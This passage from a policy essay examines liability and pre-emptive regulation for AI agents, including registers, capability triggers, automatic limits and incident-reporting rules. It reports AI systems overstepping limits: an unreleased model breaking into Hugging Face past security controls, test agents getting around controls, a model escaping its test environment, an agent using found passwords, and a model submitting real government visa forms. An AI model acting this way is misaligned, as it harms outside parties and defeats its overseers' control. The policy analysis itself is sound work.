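| Agent vendor | Required approval before deletions, or warned its customers | Proving that the vendor knew or should have known of the risk |
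| Model developer | Trained the model not to use passwords it finds | Proving that the developer's choices were careless and caused the loss |

The wholesaler has a promising claim against the vendor if the vendor's own tests had shown the agent using passwords it came across. Product liability and negligence are becoming the main ways to bring such claims, according to FKKS's *Agentic AI Part II*. A claim could allege that a vendor failed to warn its customers or that a customer was careless in choosing a vendor. A clause in the vendor's contract with the bookkeeping firm cannot block the wholesaler's claim, because the wholesaler never agreed to it, but it could require the firm to reimburse the vendor.

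The developer usually has the most money and the best knowledge of how its model fails, yet it is the hardest to hold liable. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026), published in the law and policy journal *Just Security*, finds that essential gaps in liability for agents remain, "especially for AI model developers". In the wholesaler's case, the developer could say that it supplied a general-purpose model, that the vendor gave the model its instructions and tools, and that the bookkeeping firm gave it the mailbox. If each company's choices were reasonable on their own and the harm came from the combination, negligence law may leave the wholesaler without compensation.

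If several companies were careless, the problem is smaller, because courts have long divided liability among defendants. The wholesaler must still prove what each company did. It could demand internal test records in court, but a developer that released its model's weights openly may have no record of what a particular copy did.

Under strict liability, plaintiffs would not have to prove carelessness, because the developer would have to pay even if it had done nothing wrong. Ryan Calo, a law professor, thinks American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability if they see AI as socially useful, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). Plaintiffs would then have to show that testing, release, monitoring or safeguards were careless, and the industry has few settled standards. Calo still expects negligence claims to push companies towards better controls,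 as they have in computer security.

The EU will go further from 9 December 2026, when its revised Product Liability Directive will make producers strictly liable for newly sold products that are defective, including software. But only individuals can claim, and not for property or data that they use solely for work. The wholesaler would therefore get nothing, though a family whose agent deleted its photographs might recover something.

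*When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Stanford proposal for handling these lawsuits, which starts from the principle that autonomy alone should not create a gap in responsibility. That principle rules out the weakest excuse, that the agent acted on its own, but it does not settle which company, if any, was careless.

### Harm too large for compensation

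Liability after the fact works best when accidents are frequent and the people responsible can pay. Companies learn from each judgment, and insurers raise prices for those that take too many risks. Neither condition holds for a very large disaster.

A company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $300 billion runs a project with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the developer's expected loss is at most 1% of $300 billion, or $3 billion. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives it a reason to spend only up to about $3 billion on prevention, even though spending far more would be worthwhile.

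Courts also award compensation mainly for harm that has already happened. Hugging Face stopped the July intrusion, so its losses may be modest. A claim based on those losses would give the developer only a weak reason to prevent a much worse accident. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) proposes three changes to make companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

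Ramakrishnan, writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, goes further and calls reliance on liability alone "in certain respects perverse". The threat of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating new risks and disclosing what they find, even though society depends heavily on developers to discover those risks. Liability also gives developers some reason to test, since skipping ordinary tests may itself be negligent. But a court can more easily blame a company for omitting a standard test than for failing to invent one for a danger nobody has studied yet.

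Many small users can also together create a large risk. If thousands of firms use agents built on the same model, the agents may all make the same mistake at once, and no single firm would see the pattern. Reed and colleagues worry particularly about banks, whose agents might all sell the same assets at once. British law already lets the Treasury designate a supplier as critical if its failure could threaten the financial system. The supplier must test its resilience and report to regulators before anything goes wrong. This power covers suppliers to the financial sector, so it would not apply to a model that thousands of bookkeepers and wholesalers use.

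## Proposals for rules that outlast a change in technology, 2025 to 2026

The threat of lawsuits gives a developer too little reason to prevent a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth. Legislators and researchers have therefore looked for rules that apply before harm occurs and still fit when the technology changes. The main proposals base duties on things that should change more slowly than AI models, but each still assumes something about how companies build or supply AI.

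| Design | Trigger | What it assumes | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-based regulation | A company's yearly spending on AI research | Only big spenders build the most dangerous systems | Methods cheap enough for small developers |
| Register of models | Offering a powerful model in a country | Models reach people through buyers who check the register | In-house use and downloaded copies |
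| Register of agents | An agent's dealings with other people | Agents have a lasting identity and show it | Agents that multiply or break in |
| Duties that start with a measurement | A test score or a statistic | The number keeps tracking the danger | Abilities that nobody tests for |
| Delegated updating | Whatever the agency currently specifies | Officials notice changes and act | Change faster than the agency's procedure |
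| Automatic limits | A signal that a computer can read | Harm shows in the signal, and someone can stop the agent | One harmful action that looks ordinary |

### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the law should regulate the largest AI developers the way it regulates banks. A drug changes little after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. A safe financial product can become risky overnight if the bank's processes fail, so many financial rules apply to the bank as a whole. An advanced AI model is more like the financial product, because its safety depends on the developer's monitoring and security and on the software around the model.

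One proposal's sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. Legislators could choose another figure, or count only spending on computing.

This would cover dangers that do not come from any single model. A spy might steal a training method. A developer might run hundreds of small models together, each below a compute threshold. Or it might own a highly capable agent that lacks information about biological weapons and a weaker model that can provide it, and the two would be more dangerous together than apart.

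Regulators would also not have to decide what counts as a new model. A covered company would report regularly on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in the models it was training, storing or running, and would report major decisions in between. Such a rule would have covered OpenAI's research model from the start, although the company never meant to release it.

A company might try to avoid the rule by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulators could handle that, since banking law already accounts for common control and so few companies build the most advanced models that the split would be obvious. They find small developers harder to address. The rule would not cover a firm that could build a dangerous model for $50 million, and they admit they have no very good answer to that. It also would not cover someone who downloads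 an open model and removes its safeguards for almost nothing. They still think the largest developers would need their own rules, because new kinds of risk are likely to appear there first.

The choice of company characteristic matters too, because a revenue threshold can miss an AI developer that sells nothing. California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Legislators raised this figure from $100 million to address opponents' concerns, according to a September 2025 analysis for the California Assembly. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no product could train the world's most powerful model without having to publish a safety framework or send the state summaries of its internal risks. A spending threshold would cover such a laboratory. Michigan's House Bill 4668 uses one, as Reason Foundation's *California's AI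 law works by staying narrow* explains. It applies to developers that spent at least $100 million over the past year and at least $5 million on a single model.

### Registering models and agents

American law requires manufacturers to register pesticides and medical devices, but the country has no register of AI models. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) describes how one could work. A model would not have to pass any test, but before offering one larger than OpenAI's GPT-4, a developer would tell the government in confidence how much computing and data it had used, where the data came from, how it had tested the model and what risks it knew of.

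This proposal also needs a threshold, but a badly chosen one would do less damage than it would in a law that imposes expensive duties. Hadfield, a law professor, wants the threshold to mark the point beyond which the government lacks knowledge, without implying that larger models are dangerous.

Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, just as employers must check that a new employee is legally allowed to work. Software might run this check each time it sent the model a request. If the government discovered a serious danger, it could suspend the registration, and law-abiding businesses would quickly stop using the model.

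That works only for models that have buyers. Nobody outside OpenAI used its research model, so suspending the model's registration would have stopped nothing. Hadfield leaves open whether a business must check an open model it downloads and runs itself, and notes that such models were considerably smaller than GPT-4 at the time. The question is more urgent now that the best downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones.

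Hadfield also proposes registering agents, so that people who deal with an agent can find out who is responsible for it. Companies already register an address where anyone suing them can deliver legal papers. Under a similar rule, the Lisbon travel agency could look up the agent that accepted its $900 fare and learn whom to contact about a dispute. Hadfield thinks agents may eventually need to become legal persons, like companies, that can own property, sue and be sued.

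Registration suits agents that do business, because others can refuse to deal with an unregistered one. It would have helped the food wholesaler much less, because the agent entered the company's system with someone else's password and would not have needed to show a registration. Regulators would also have to decide what counts as one agent. OpenAI's hacking test involved about 1,200 agents that shared a message board, and it is unclear whether they would need one registration or 1,200.

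### Duties that start with a measurement

Legislators could also pass a law now with duties that begin only when something measurable happens. Skladany's *Adaptive AI Laws* proposes higher unemployment benefits and taxes on the rich if job losses mount, and better sick leave if employment grows. Once a model reaches a set score on a benchmark, a rule might ban its developer from training it on research about people's psychological weaknesses. Other duties could increase gradually as models improve.

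Skladany, also a law professor, expects this to give companies more certainty because they would know in advance how the law would respond, though not when. An ordinary recession might set off the job-loss rule unless the law explained how to isolate AI's effect, which economists could dispute for years. Legislators must also think of the right measurement beforehand. In 2021, the EU AI Act's drafters would probably not have included a rule for general-purpose chatbots, since they did not expect a system without a fixed purpose.

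Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a more serious objection to triggers based on capability. If a developer's duties begin when it finds a dangerous ability, it has a reason not to look for one. Abilities are also hardest to measure during training, when some of the danger may first arise.

The objection is weaker if someone other than the company does the measuring. A company cannot easily influence unemployment statistics, and independent testers have less reason to overlook a dangerous ability. But a statistic records harm only after it has happened. That delay is tolerable for job losses, which benefit payments can partly make up for, but not for an engineered epidemic. Rules triggered by measured effects therefore suit gradual harms. Rules triggered by a model's capabilities need outside testers with access to unreleased models.

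### Letting officials change the definition

A legislature can instead let an agency revise the trigger as technology changes. Legislators removed such a provision from SB 53 before passing it, and the Assembly analysis lists the removal among the concessions to opponents.

Letting officials decide which companies a law covers has drawbacks. A company planning a training run months ahead cannot be sure which duties will apply when the run finishes, though a fixed notice period would reduce this uncertainty. The officials are also an obvious target for lobbying, and voters cannot remove them directly. The EU addresses accountability by letting Parliament or the Council block changes the Commission makes to the AI Act's compute threshold.

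So far, officials have tended to leave such powers unused, as with the training thresholds, or to use them timidly, as American bank regulators did with conduits in 2004. Delegation lets officials act without waiting for a new law, but they still need the staff and the will to do so.

Hadfield would delegate some regulatory work to private companies. In a "regulatory market", the government sets a required outcome. For example, a model must not make it easier for terrorists to build a biological weapon than existing tools do. Licensed firms compete to turn that outcome into technical requirements and to check whether developers meet them. These firms could update their tests much faster than a legislature could. But each developer would choose its own regulator, so the government would have to stop the firms from attracting customers by being lenient. It would also need a way to tell whether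 they were achieving the outcome, which is hard when the outcome is a small change in the risk of a rare attack.

California has adopted a milder scheme. SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed in 2026, creates government-approved auditors, but developers do not have to hire them (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). If people sue a company over harm from its AI, an audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

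### Automatic limits on agents

Stock exchanges' price bands halt trading without anyone having to decide that something is wrong. A similar limit could stop an AI agent when it spends too much, deletes too many files or connects to an unfamiliar system. Hadfield's register comes close to providing a way to stop agents, if software checks an agent's registration before each transaction.

Staff let OpenAI's hacking test continue after a security alert, which shows why automatic limits might be useful. A control that ended any test whose agents reached an unapproved address would not have depended on staff judgement. It would have had to run where the agents could not tamper with it, since they had already got past other controls.

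But agents have no equivalent of a share price. A spending cap would have protected the traveller with $400, because the risk was the amount spent. The coding agent at PocketOS caused its damage by deleting a single storage volume, so a limit on deletions would have had to be zero to prevent this. Agents also don't run on a group of venues that can all stop together, because a developer can halt a model on its own servers but not the copies people have downloaded.

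Shutting off a popular model also does harm if hospitals and payroll departments depend on it. Limits on individual agents would cause less disruption than shutting the model off for everyone. These limits would be checked before each payment or deletion, as brokers check orders before sending them, but they would not stop thousands of agents from making the same small mistake at once.

### What companies and governments proposed after the summer

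On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing. It was the first major AI developer to request changes to the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Developers would have to monitor these models for behaviour that could "bypass a third party’s security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. Two years earlier, OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, which would have covered unreleased models. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI still welcomed the proposal, because many policymakers are surprised to hear that a model can be dangerous before its release. A Business Insider journalist was more cynical, saying that OpenAI could both advertise its models' hacking skill and take credit for restraint.

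OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* later recommended that governments require developers, companies that host models, businesses that offer AI products, and those businesses' users to secure the systems they control. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place duties only on developers, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes. Duties based on control would also cover companies that rent out machines for running open models, and would shift some of the burden away from OpenAI.

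New York and Illinois have passed laws resembling California's SB 53. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three states rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, and argues that this is the right place to start because detailed rules would fall behind the technology. OpenAI supports the New York and Illinois laws, which The Next Web describes as stricter than California's. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, whereas California usually allows 15 days. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that New York pass its confidential reports to other states through a system that financial regulators already use. This would help states without such a law, but they would receive only the information developers had reported to New York.

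The White House's new Super Intelligence Force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then appointed an official to design a reporting process, while federal agencies published voluntary practices, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026).

California's government went further in recommendations on 18 November, for which Hadfield was one of four outside advisers. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists state safety standards for all AI companies, independent testing from training onwards, wider incident reporting and a power to order an emergency shutdown. Testing during training does not depend on a release, so it would still apply if companies moved to using their models in-house.

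The state also wants the power to cap recursive self-improvement, which it describes as a model designing its own successor "without human input". A developer might easily get around that wording by having an employee approve each design, however quickly, and calling that human input. Most of these ideas also need new legislation, and Californian laws normally take effect the following January.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, proposed federal legislation the same month. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, evaluators working inside each company, limits on recursive self-improvement and government control over the pace of development. One limit would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

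The waiting period would begin when a company first uses a model internally, so the company could not avoid it by keeping the model unreleased. But the rule depends on models improving in large steps. If a company improved its model slightly every week, no version would be much stronger than the one before. Legislators could require each version to be compared with the one from 90 days earlier, but they would need a reliable way to measure the difference.

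Evaluators inside the company depend less on any particular business model, because they can follow the work whatever form it takes. Their usefulness depends on what the company lets them examine and publish. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called them "regulatory capture".

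The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, concentrated on making SB 53 work. Its paper *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as a way out of a dilemma, in which acting too early may entrench bad rules but waiting may leave people unprotected. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose evidence, and gives the state some ways to check it. This approach comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote after the veto of SB 1047.

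The Carnegie report says California still has to make early choices about which companies to cover, how detailed their safety frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports by urgency. It also concludes that the state must strengthen independent testing and make sure it hears about serious incidents. The last point is the most pressing, because a law meant to gather evidence did not require a report on the Hugging Face intrusion. (Some contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law, including Anthropic, OpenAI and California's Office of Emergency Services.)

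### Rewriting a duty to report

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends that reporting laws cover training, testing and internal use, and that they include near misses. Rewriting a simple rule shows how much depends on the wording. Suppose a law modelled loosely on the EU AI Act says:

> A developer that has placed a model on the market must report any serious harm the model causes.

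A version based on outside effects could say:

> A developer must report any action by a model it runs, released or not, that enters or changes someone else's computer system in a way the developer did not intend.

An incident Anthropic disclosed in October is a good test. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, Hoefer reports. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised.

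| Event | Original rule | OpenAI's wording | Rewritten rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model breaks into Hugging Face | No report | Report | Report |
| A model under test files 20 visa applications | No report | No report | Report |
| Agents write 18,000 posts on a dormant wiki | No report | Probably no report | Report |
| A customer's agent accepts a $900 fare by mistake | No report | No report | Report |
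| A model escapes its test environment but touches nothing outside | No report | Possibly a report | No report |
| A released chatbot helps someone make a poison that injures people | Report | No report | No report |

The new wording covers all three real incidents without anyone having to determine whether the model was on the market or how much harm it did. OpenAI's wording doesn't cover the visa applications because the model bypassed no security controls and exposed no confidential information.

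A report of the $900 fare would be a false alarm. The agent changed the travel agency's booking records in a way its developer did not intend, and a popular agent might make thousands of such mistakes a day. Regulators could easily overlook a report of a break-in among so many others.

Legislators could require a report only when the owner of the outside system had not given permission. That would exclude the fare, but a developer could argue that it had permission to file the visa applications because the website accepts forms from anyone. Legislators could instead limit the rule to a developer's own tests and internal use, which would still cover the visa applications but not a break-in by an agent working for a customer.

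Sorting incidents by seriousness would be better. A developer would have a few days to report any time a model it runs got past a security control, or took or destroyed someone's data. Every three months, it would list the smaller unintended effects of its own tests, much as large developers already send California summaries of internal risk. That list would include the visa applications, but the developer would not have to report the fare.

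The length of the reporting deadline also matters. If OpenAI had been required to report what its staff found on 27 June, California's usual 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, the second day of the break-in at Hugging Face. New York's 72-hour deadline would have passed well before the break-in began.

The rewritten rule handles the poison case worse than the original does, because that harm passes through a person rather than a computer system. Legislators should therefore keep the old duty and add the rewritten rule to it.

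It also doesn't cover a model that escapes but touches no outside system, which is the kind of near miss GovAI wants regulators to hear about. A further clause could require developers to report whenever a model gets past a containment barrier, but it would work only alongside minimum standards for containment, because a developer that built no barriers would have nothing to report. Agents can also do damage inside the developer's systems. OpenAI says its models compromised parts of its own research infrastructure, which would not count as an outside system.

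However a reporting rule is worded, a developer cannot report an incident it does not know about. SB 53 also lets members of the public report incidents, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, but a victim may not know which developer's agent was responsible. GovAI therefore recommends more reliable ways to trace agents to their developers, and rules on which records developers must keep.

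The rule also covers only models that the developer runs. Extending it to companies that host open models would cover many of the others, but not those that people download and run at home.
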